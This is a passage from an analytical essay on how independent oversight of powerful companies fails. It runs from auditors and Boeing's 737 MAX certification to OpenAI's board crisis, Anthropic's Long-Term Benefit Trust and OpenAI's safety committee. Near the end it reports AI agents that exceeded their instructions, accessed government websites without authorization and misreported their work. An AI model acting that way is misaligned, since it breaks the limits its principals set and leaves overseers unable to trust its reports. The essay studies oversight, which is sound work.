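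Unlike the Gujarat experiment, the study had no independent check on whether the auditors were right. Reynolds and Francis assumed that auditors treat small clients objectively. If auditors were too lenient with small clients, they could have been a little stricter with large ones and still too lenient with both.

Their measure of importance is also rough. They estimated fees from the logarithm of each company's sales, because earlier research had found that fees and sales move together. On this scale, a company with $10 billion in sales counts as only 1.75 times as important as one with $10 million (arithmetic). So an "important" client in their data may often have been an ordinary company at an office with few clients, and much less often a very large one.

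Francis held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the Big Five. He sent the paper to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, when it was considering whether to stop auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audit. The findings favored the firms, though his tie to KPMG doesn't make them wrong.

Later research partly supports them. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite a 2009 study by Li that also found stricter reporting on clients that were large relative to the office. But *The effect of big four office size on audit quality* reports that larger offices issued more going-concern warnings and allowed less earnings management, even after accounting for each client's relative importance. This fits DeAngelo's argument that an auditor with plenty of other business is freer to be strict. Large offices can also turn clients away more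 easily, and *Does office size matter in client acceptance decisions* (2022) reports that they were less likely to accept high-risk ones between 2003 and 2012. Their record may therefore look better partly because they avoided the hardest cases.

### When reputation outweighs the client

DeAngelo assumed that an auditor's other clients would leave if they learned that it had covered up a fault. That depends on what the clients want, and in two markets reputation made overseers worse because clients preferred leniency. New York drivers whose cars failed inspection were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year, and a station known for passing doubtful cars would attract more drivers. An audit firm in Gujarat could likewise win business with a reputation for leniency.

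Accountants write for a different audience, the investors and lenders who rely on a company's audit and can sue if a bad one costs them money. The possible damages grow with the size of the client. Reynolds and Francis calculated that damages from a lawsuit over a 10 percent fall in the value of a company like General Motors would have exceeded the yearly worldwide revenue of any Big Five firm. They also cite a 1990 study by Wilson and Grimlund, who found that local offices had more trouble keeping and attracting clients after the SEC judged their audits deficient. So as a client gets larger, an audit office's possible losses can grow faster than its fees.

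The disaster also has to come soon enough and be clear enough for people to blame the overseer. An auditor's going-concern warning covers a single year, so if a company goes bankrupt six months after a clean report, everyone can see that the auditor gave no warning. Bad mortgage ratings could go unnoticed as long as house prices kept rising, and the agencies kept collecting fees in the meantime.

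| Overseer | Who chooses it | Who can punish leniency | When a missed fault comes to light | Treatment of valued clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution auditor in Gujarat | The plant | The regulator, which rarely checked reports | Seldom, unless someone measures again | Lenient |
| Car inspector in New York | The driver | The state, which can suspend or revoke a license | Seldom | More lenient where rivals are close |
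| Rating agency | The issuer | Investors, by trusting its ratings less | When the market falls, perhaps years later | Apparently more generous to large issuers |
| Big Five audit office | The company | Investors, through lawsuits; the SEC | Often within a year, if the company fails | Slightly stricter with important clients |

The table compares only four kinds of overseer, and they differ in many other ways, so it supports this explanation without proving it. Some chance of punishment is not enough to keep overseers strict. New York revoked the licenses of 66 vehicle inspection stations in 2010 and suspended another 109, yet stations with nearby rivals still passed more cars. The prospect of ruin doesn't always work either. Arthur Andersen's partners had as much to lose as any auditors in the world, but the firm, one of the Big Five accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after the scandal over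 its audits of the energy company Enron.

### When the reviewers work for the company

A public regulator may have to rely on the staff of the company it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, do part of the certification work on Boeing's aircraft. The FAA approved the first model of the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a sensor gave it faulty data.

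The most detailed official account is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's staff spent 18 months on it, interviewed about two dozen people and received roughly 600,000 pages of records. They described two failures that would need different remedies.

One problem was that warnings never reached the FAA. In 2016 an authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing, including about repeated MCAS activation and the effect of faulty sensor data on the system, Business Jet Traveler reported. The representative didn't tell the FAA, and Boeing didn't change the design adequately. Boeing engineers had also worried that the plane lacked synthetic airspeed, a backup for its airspeed readings. The House Transportation Committee concluded that Boeing either dismissed such concerns or failed to address them properly,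 according to Courthouse News. In preliminary findings released that March, the committee (2020) had already called the representatives' position an inherent conflict of interest, because they acted for the FAA while working for Boeing.

The other failure happened inside the FAA. Several career officials documented cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to the House report quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that these cases were consistent with a draft survey of FAA employees about the agency's safety culture. The government paid the experts' salaries, so independent funding would not have solved the problem. They found and reported faults, but they couldn't make their managers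 act.

The committee blamed regulatory capture, but not everyone accepted its account. Its Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and its Republicans did not endorse it, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane*. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee answered that the rules were inadequate if a plane could follow them and crash twice in five months. Investigators studied this aircraft because it crashed, so the case can show how delegated review fails but not how often. The committee also noted that aviation had become much safer over the previous two decades.

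Congress changed the system in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each new representative, and supervisors at companies that make large airliners can face a civil penalty for interfering with representatives' work. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. But the representatives still work for the manufacturer, so the law limits the pressure on them without removing its main source.

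### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat reform is an attractive model for AI audits, and some proposals borrow from it, but random assignment works best with many auditors. In the experiment's second year, 27 firms shared the plants under the new rules, so an average firm had about a 1 in 27 chance of being assigned any particular plant and little reason to please it. If only three evaluators could test the most advanced models, each would have a 1 in 3 chance of being assigned the same developer next time, and so more reason to please it.

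Rechecks look easier to copy, because a second team can rerun a test on exactly the same version of a model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. But the results would be harder to judge. Gujarat limited particles to 150 milligrams per cubic meter, and nobody has agreed on a similar number for how readily a model may deceive its users. A recheck could expose misreported results, but it would reveal much less about whether the tests were hard enough, because a lenient evaluator could choose easy tests, report the scores truthfully and pass every recheck.

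Adding more evaluators could backfire if developers choose among them. In New York, each nearby rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 points at established inspection stations but by 0.29 points at stations in their first year. New AI evaluators also need to win their first clients and may be tempted to do so by being lenient. Automated tests that leave an evaluator little discretion might reduce this risk, since competition had almost no effect on pass rates for cars that were harder to pass fraudulently.

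The reassuring finding about accountants probably applies least to AI evaluators. Australian auditing guidance, which Reynolds and Francis cite, suggests that an office should get no more than about 15 percent of its fees from one client. An evaluator that served three developers equally would get 33 percent from each. Fear for its reputation would also do most to keep it honest about the faults that users would soon find anyway. If it overlooked an easy way around a model's safeguards, users might discover the mistake within days of release. If it overlooked a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon, years might pass before anyone did so, and investigators might never connect the weapon to the model.

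The Boeing case depends less on these differences. AI developers also rely on their own employees to review their products, and an employee who finds a fault in a model can meet the same obstacles as one who finds a fault in an aircraft. Two useful questions about any AI reviewer are whether they can take a concern outside the company without a manager's permission, and whether the people who receive it have ever backed a reviewer against the company.

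None of these studies tested whether overseers go easier on a company because they expect it to become powerful. The study by He and colleagues compared issuers that were already large with small ones, and the auditors and inspectors were trying to keep the customers they had. Overseers may well go easy on an AI developer because of what it could become, but for now only theory supports the idea.

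## Test whether a board can overrule management

The Boeing employees who saw faults in the 737 MAX had to persuade a manager to act. A board of directors shouldn't have that problem, because it appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him. Anyone relying on that power should first check whether the board can dismiss him without anyone else's consent, whether it has sources of information besides him, and whether staff and investors can take their work and money elsewhere if it dismisses him.

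OpenAI's board had full power to dismiss its chief executive in November 2023. But it depended on him for much of its information and had no way to keep the staff or the investors.

### Five days at OpenAI

In 2019 OpenAI, until then purely a nonprofit, created a company that could pay investors a capped return, and left the nonprofit's board in control. By November 2023 the board had six members. Four of them wanted to remove Sam Altman: the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, and two directors from outside the company, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Four votes were enough, and Microsoft, the largest investor, couldn't block them because it had no seat on the board.

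On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired and that the announcement was about to go out. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) summarises this account from a book by the journalist Karen Hao, based on more than 300 interviews. The board said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. She had complained to the board about Altman's management, but now she tried to bring him back. By the end of the weekend the board had replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch.

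On Monday, Microsoft's chief executive announced that Altman would lead a new research group there. OpenAI's employees then published a letter demanding that Altman return and the directors resign, and wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, so one of the four directors had changed sides. Many employees also had money at stake. Investors had been preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead after a mass resignation.

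The board agreed on Tuesday to take Altman back. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman of the new board, and its other members were the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo (Fortune, 2023). Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

### What the directors had been told

Toner has since said that the board could not trust Altman, its main source of information. In an interview reported by Fortune (2024), she said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman always had an innocent explanation when they raised a concern, and that it took years before all four concluded that they couldn't believe him. Her most relevant charge, quoted in ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*, is that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the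 company's few formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" for the directors to know how well those processes worked.

Some support came in 2026 from testimony in *Musk v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an early backer who now runs a rival AI company, claims that OpenAI illegally betrayed its nonprofit founding. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Murati was under oath, but she runs a company that competes with OpenAI, and she was describing what Altman told her, not what he told the directors.

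After Altman's return, OpenAI had the law firm WilmerHale review the dismissal. The company published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, trust between the directors and Altman had broken down, and the directors had acted within their discretion in removing him, but his conduct did not require it. They had also moved quickly, without warning important stakeholders or investigating fully, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

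OpenAI cited this review in response to Toner because the lawyers had concluded that concerns about product safety did not prompt the dismissal. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, the AI critic Gary Marcus calls the contrast between safety and trust a red herring. Toner had complained about honesty, and the lawyers' finding about trust fits her account. She had also written in 2023 that the directors wanted only to be able to supervise the company, not to slow its work. The episode is therefore better evidence of whether a board can remove a chief executive than of whether one would block a dangerous model.

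### Why the dismissal failed

One explanation is commercial leverage. The employees could leave together, and Microsoft had the money and computers to employ them, so the directors risked being left in charge of an empty company. Murati still held this view in June 2026, when she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted to bring Altman back. If she is right, a better-prepared board would lose too, unless it had first made leaving harder or staying more attractive.

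Others blame the directors' preparation. Marcus's *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board* quotes the journalist Kara Swisher calling them "a clod of a board". The directors appointed an interim chief executive who turned against the decision within days, and they asked employees to accept a serious accusation without evidence. On this account, a board could win by securing its interim chief's commitment beforehand and publishing its reasons on the first day.

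Swisher also thought the board had no legitimate reason to doubt Altman's honesty. If the case was weak, better preparation would mostly have led the directors to drop it. But the employees signed their letter without seeing the board's evidence, so the strength of that evidence can't explain much of their reaction. They saw that the board wouldn't describe its evidence, and many may have assumed it had none.

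These explanations overlap because the staff's leverage depended on what each employee expected the others to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee's shares will be worth $1 million if the company survives and nothing if it collapses, while moving to Microsoft is worth $400,000. She should stay if she thinks the company has more than a 40 percent chance of surviving. That chance depends on how many of her colleagues stay, and they are making the same calculation. Most employees will therefore do what they expect the others to do, whether that is staying or leaving.

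Someone as prominent as Murati could therefore change the result by changing what everyone expected. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way opinion would go, without realising that she was the one who determined it. The number of signatures probably overstates how many people would have left, because signing a threat is much easier than carrying it out, and nobody would have to leave if the board gave in.

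The pseudonymous writer Gwern offered a possible reason why the directors didn't prepare better, in a comment at the time that Willison (2023) reproduced. The board couldn't agree how to fill its vacancies, because both sides knew that new directors friendly to Altman would give him a permanent majority. If Gwern was right, the four directors might soon lose their own majority, and every week spent on preparation increased that risk. Consulting Microsoft or the senior staff would also have risked warning Altman.

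A more recent reversal suggests that time to think isn't enough. In November 2026, Jensen Huang left as chief executive of Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, after disclosures about his private life raised national security questions. The board considered and rejected his offer to return. Days later it reinstated him after pressure from President Trump, who told CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do", according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Investors also wanted him back, and Nvidia's shares rose more than 31 percent that day, though they remained far below October's peak.

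Mint's *Why Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia should make Anthropic sit up* compares the Nvidia directors' loss of credibility to that of OpenAI's directors. However, the Nvidia dispute didn't concern the safety of an AI model, and no president intervened for Altman in 2023. Nvidia's directors also owed duties to shareholders who had lost a lot of money, so reinstating Huang may have been the right decision by the standards of an ordinary company. But they had already considered reinstating him and refused, so their reversal is hard to attribute to haste.

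It seems that OpenAI's directors had to give in because they had too little leverage, and they probably lost so completely because they were poorly prepared. A board that expects a similar fight could have an outside firm investigate before it acts, and prepare a version of the findings that it can publish. Long before any dispute, it could also negotiate with its main investors for a promise not to hire the company's staff as a group. Investors would probably resist this and courts might not enforce it, but if an investor refused, the board would at least know that it might not have that investor's support in a dispute.

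### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power over the chief executive than OpenAI's board had. It can elect and remove most of the directors, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei. Trustees who wanted to remove him would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them with people who agreed.

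The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs the group. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported in October 2026 that the physicist Christopher Stubbs had joined a group that included Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the national security expert Richard Fontaine. The trustees' special shares give them no claim on the company's profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public.

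The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who held each board seat in early October 2026, before the public offering:

| Seats | Who elects them | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The Trust | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis; one seat vacant |
| 2 | Common shareholders | Dario Amodei; Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and his sister |
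| 1 | Preferred shareholders | Yasmin Razavi |

With all four seats filled, the Trust's directors could outvote the other three. But Jay Kreps resigned in May, and more than four months later the Trust hadn't replaced him, which left three directors on each side. The chief executive normally breaks a tie. He couldn't if he had a conflict of interest, as he surely would over his own dismissal, but a tied motion fails anyway. The trustees could have restored the majority at any time by appointing someone. Perhaps they were searching carefully, or perhaps they didn't expect a vote in which it would matter.

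The trustees get most of their information from the company. Anthropic sends them reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it, and loops found that it must also give them advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The reports and notice help, but the trustees still rely on staff who answer to Amodei unless they hire their own experts or talk to employees privately.

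### Who can change the Trust

Writing in 2023 on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the Trust's designers described three ways to amend it. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees could also agree on one with the board, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of directors. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would grow over time. The designers defended this last route as a failsafe, because nobody had tried such an arrangement before and they wanted a way to correct it if it went wrong.

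Critics see the same failsafe as a way for stockholders to remove the Trust when it becomes inconvenient. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic has never publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders dislike. Loops found no clause in the company's certificate of incorporation that would let shareholders override the trustees, and so inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement. When loops wrote, Anthropic had not published that agreement or a separate voting agreement that might restrict whom the Trust can appoint.

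Fortune (2026) described a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's and treated the failsafe, the investors' power to end the arrangement, as the key difference. Investors may be more willing to fund a company if they can remove trustees who behave unreasonably. But a safety ruling that costs investors a lot of money will look unreasonable to many of them, so they are most likely to use the failsafe in the cases the Trust was created to handle.

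Since the public offering, a majority of the seven founders decides how to cast the founders' 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. Other employees receive shares that vote only on certain matters. Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which implies that overruling it is one of those matters. If so, Anthropic's staff would have a formal means of override, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign.

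No public dispute has yet tested any of this. When Zachary Robinson left the Trust, Anthropic published a statement in which he praised its leaders' commitment to safety. That is some evidence of good relations, though a departing trustee with complaints might well have kept them out of a company announcement. The trustees may never have needed to confront management, or they may have held back because they expected to lose.

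The Trust's appointments provide a little more evidence. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and the three directors in the table did make their careers in business or government. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, two of them, Liddell and Narasimhan, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Experienced executives may be better than AI researchers at standing up to a chief executive, but they will probably depend more on the company's experts to tell them when they should.

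Anthropic could lose funding too if a ruling delayed an important model and reduced its sales. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, based on documents filed with the offering, that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. But Mowshowitz puts the money Anthropic already has on hand at $131 billion, more than four times that amount. Its board would therefore be under much less immediate pressure than OpenAI's was in 2023, at least until the company's large computing bills come due.

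### The pull of equity

Shareholders have a financial reason to want a company to be commercial, whatever its founding documents say. Even if a trust's members hold no shares, the staff and investors they depend on may hold many. Staff can resign, investors can withhold money, and over time both can influence appointments. Toner and McCauley reached a similar conclusion from their experience at OpenAI. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) summarises an article in which they argued that self-governance was not enough and that AI companies needed regulation.

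In a November 2026 interview reported by Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026), Altman instead attributed the support of OpenAI's employees to his having brought together people who believed in the same mission. The letter is consistent with either explanation, since someone who cared only about the mission and someone who cared only about the share sale both had reason to sign it. Altman also said that owning no equity in OpenAI had been a mistake because it confused people. His lack of shares didn't help the board that dismissed him, because the shares at risk belonged to employees.

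Anthropic's founders have offered a different answer by pledging to give 80 percent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The pledge reduces their personal stake but leaves it very large. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Dario Amodei, including some options, which were worth about $20.4 billion at the offer price. If he gives away 80 percent, he keeps about $4.1 billion, and a ruling that lowered the share price by 5 percent would cost him about $200 million. It would also cost his chosen charities about $800 million, and a generous person might care about that loss even more than his own.

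A stronger reply is that staff can also leave because a company isn't careful enough. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2020 to pursue their own approach to AI safety. If enough of Anthropic's researchers would resign when management ignored a safety ruling, their ability to leave would protect the Trust. The public offering could make such resignations more or less likely. Employees can now see every day what a delay costs them, but those who have sold some shares can better afford to resign on principle.

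## Test whether a release committee can stop a launch

A release committee is a standing body whose review a model must pass before the company releases it. It can refuse an unsafe model without the drastic step of dismissing the chief executive. Staff then have less reason to resign, and investors lose some sales instead of the leader they backed. So a release committee ought to find it easier to rule against management than OpenAI's directors did in 2023, if it really has the power to refuse.

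A test of a release committee's power should check whether a launch needs the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee objects. It should also check whether the committee's remit covers training and internal use, who briefs the committee, and whether it publishes its decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a good test case because two attorneys general wrote its powers into their agreements with the company.

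### How OpenAI's committee got its powers

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, six months after Altman's return. Its members were four directors, including Altman, and five senior employees (OpenAI, 2024), so Altman and his subordinates held six of the nine places. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. Such a committee might improve a safety process, but nobody could expect it to overrule the chief executive.

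Fortune (2024) reported that Altman left the committee that September, when it gained the power to delay launches rather than only make recommendations. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described the committee and the full board as sharing oversight of launches, so it was not yet clear whose decision would stand if they disagreed.

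The October 2025 agreements with California and Delaware strengthened the committee's position. The table draws on the California Attorney General's memorandum and the Delaware Department of Justice's summary.

| Subject | What the agreements provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Halting a release | The committee can require safety measures, up to a halt, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit release | How the committee votes, and how long a halt can last |
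| Approval | A contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions | Which actions count |
| Information | The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives what its directors receive | What happens if management doesn't tell the directors |
| Motive | Members may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests | How anyone would prove a breach |
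| Resources | The company must supply the staff and technology that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge | How much of this the committee gets |
| Changes | The nonprofit must warn California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority | Whether he could prevent the change |

If OpenAI tried to abolish the committee's power to halt releases, California's attorney general could argue that this breached their agreement, which says the committee "will continue to have" that power. The two sides must settle disputes in a San Francisco court, and neither can end the agreement alone. But the agreement protects the committee only if an attorney general is willing to sue, and a subtler change, such as appointing more agreeable members, might not breach it.

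Much therefore depends on the nonprofit's board, to which the committee belongs. By September 2026, all ten of its directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI had to name a second nonprofit-only director by late October but had not yet done so, and the two directors it added in July joined both boards. Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, told the news outlet CalMatters that the committee needed more independence to work effectively.

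Individual members can have conflicts of interest too. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a major OpenAI customer, so delaying a model could inconvenience his company. But he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, which is better evidence of independence than exists for most directors.

### Whether silence means yes or no

Suppose a committee of four decides by majority, and each member independently has a 30 percent chance of opposing a risky launch. If the launch needs the committee's approval, three members must vote for it. Two opponents can then stop it, and the chance of having at least two is about 35 percent. If the launch goes ahead unless the committee votes to block it, stopping it takes three opponents, and the chance falls to about 8 percent, even though each member is just as likely to oppose the launch.

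The rule also affects how much courage a member needs. A member who withholds approval can say she is waiting for better evidence, which management then has to provide. If she has to propose a block instead, she must start a fight, perhaps after a launch date has been announced. Retaliation seems more likely in that case, and she would face it while the company loses money every day.

It is hard to tell which rule OpenAI's committee works under. An "effective approval right" suggests launches wait for its consent. But the California memorandum defines that right as consistent with practice before the restructuring, and outsiders had never seen that practice. Kolter described the committee's powers more modestly in an Associated Press interview that SecurityWeek's *Who is Zico Kolter?* carried in November 2025, saying it could "request delays" until the company had taken certain precautions.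 The contract that creates the approval right would probably show which rule applies. OpenAI had to give the contract to the attorney general but has not published it.

The committee may also lack the power to stop internal testing. Both agreements let it oversee model development as well as deployment, but they explicitly let it halt only the release of models or systems. The July attack on Hugging Face began while OpenAI was still testing its models internally, so there was no release to halt. The approval right might cover such tests if they count as "safety and security" actions, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets those words.

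A committee designer can avoid this problem by listing the decisions that need approval. The list might include starting a large training run, giving a new model access to the internet, letting employees use it, and releasing it to customers. Each extra item would slow research, so a company would reasonably want the committee to decide quickly. But the committee should not accept a deadline after which silence counts as approval, since management could then get approval just by waiting.

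### What the committee can find out

Company leaders brief OpenAI's committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. Under the 2024 arrangements, members also have regular contact with the safety and security teams, which gives them a second source of information, but those teams work for the same leaders. OpenAI's 2023 board complained that it depended on Altman for information, and the committee has a lesser version of the same problem.

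The committee chair's access to the company's board meetings is of limited help because he receives only what the directors receive, so he will miss anything that management keeps from them or doesn't notice. Weeks before the Hugging Face attack, employees had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation involved and advised that stopping it was unnecessary. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee.

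Committee members with other jobs can't investigate a company of OpenAI's size on their own. When Kolter gave his interview, Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode said he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later, Not For Private Gain, whose report Calvin co-wrote, found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a grantmaking organization.

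The committee may have more power to fix this than it has used. The California memorandum entitles the nonprofit to use of the company's employees and technology, and if the two sides can't agree on what it reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. Lending the committee three full-time analysts would cost OpenAI almost nothing, so if management resisted, the committee would learn something about how management might respond to a harder ruling. But borrowed employees would still have careers at the company to protect, so it would be better to let the committee hire its own.

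### Two requests for delay

In the November 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. He answered six months later, when he testified under oath at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". Many other times, its requests for information or more data before its final review had ended up delaying the model. He said management had not pushed back.

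Kolter's account of the two requests is the strongest public evidence that OpenAI's committee does more than approve what it is shown. He had a reason to present the committee as effective, since OpenAI was defending itself against a claim that it had abandoned its nonprofit purpose. But inventing the requests would have been a serious risk, because colleagues could easily have contradicted him.

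Kolter didn't give the details needed to judge how much this proves. The lack of resistance would be impressive if the committee held back a flagship model for two months while a rival was gaining customers, but almost any management would have agreed to three more days to finish a test. The two requests came over about twenty months, and nobody can calculate how often the committee objected without knowing how many models it reviewed.

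The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee too much to argue. It may also mean that members ask only for what they expect managers to accept, which is more worrying because conflict would then appear only when a danger called for an expensive ruling. A short public record would help show which explanation is right. It could list the date each model came to the committee, the launch date management wanted and the actual launch date, without revealing how the model works.

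### OpenAI's holds in August and September 2026

OpenAI stopped or slowed its own work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. Right after the Hugging Face attack, it paused its most advanced models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work individually.

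On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in a coming model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI's own safety policy required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards.

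Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest scheduled run remained on hold until 28 August. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but that the attack had shown how urgent they were.

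OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that these measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. It estimates that the new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models use to run. That is a lasting expense, and a company interested only in appearances would probably have avoided it.

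OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, in its *Path to Astra* (2026), and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited access to the strongest cyber tools and acknowledged that this would also prevent some agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems.

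Twenty-seven days passed between the first warning about Astra and its release. OpenAI's revenue was about $109 million a day that quarter, based on an unnamed source's report of $10 billion for the quarter. If Astra would have raised revenue by 5 percent (an invented figure), a 27-day delay cost about $147 million, or 1.5 percent of the quarter's revenue. The real cost may have been lower, because Astra might not have been ready on 7 August. So OpenAI showed that it would accept a modest loss for safety, but this is weak evidence of whether it would accept a loss ten times as large.

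In late September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and gone onto government websites without authorization. It set no date for resuming. On 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized task and for telling users what work it had done. The model was less likely than earlier ones to give up when a task became difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits.

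The commercial cost of withholding GPT-6.1 is hard to judge. OpenAI had released its predecessor only 25 days earlier, so it gave up an upgrade but still had a new model to sell. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* mentions criticism in reviews of that predecessor, which an upgrade might have addressed. Withholding the model may also have contributed to the stall in OpenAI's revenue that autumn. But businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI might have withheld the model for purely commercial reasons.

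The timing also suggests political motives. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. Altman had by then joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. In August, after security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, members of Congress were already working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). But there was also pressure against caution, since Trump had dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and OpenAI's competitors were still selling their models.

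### Whether anyone overruled management

No oversight body is known to have overruled OpenAI's management in any of these holds. OpenAI's announcements of 7 and 18 August don't mention the Safety and Security Committee. Neither do the CBS News, Beaumont and ITPro reports on the GPT-6.1 decision, which quote Jain, a company employee. It is unknown whether the committee took part in that decision.

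| Hold | Who announced it | How long it lasted | Main cost | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal work on Astra | OpenAI | From 7 August; many tasks still paused on 18 August | Delayed research | Recent break-ins by AI models; Congress |
| Training of models meant for release | OpenAI | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Delayed research; extra monitoring | The same |
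| GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber tools | OpenAI | From the release on 3 September, with no end date announced | Lost use by legitimate defenders | The same |
| Training of the most advanced models | OpenAI | From late September, with no end date announced | Not disclosed | Unauthorized use of government websites |
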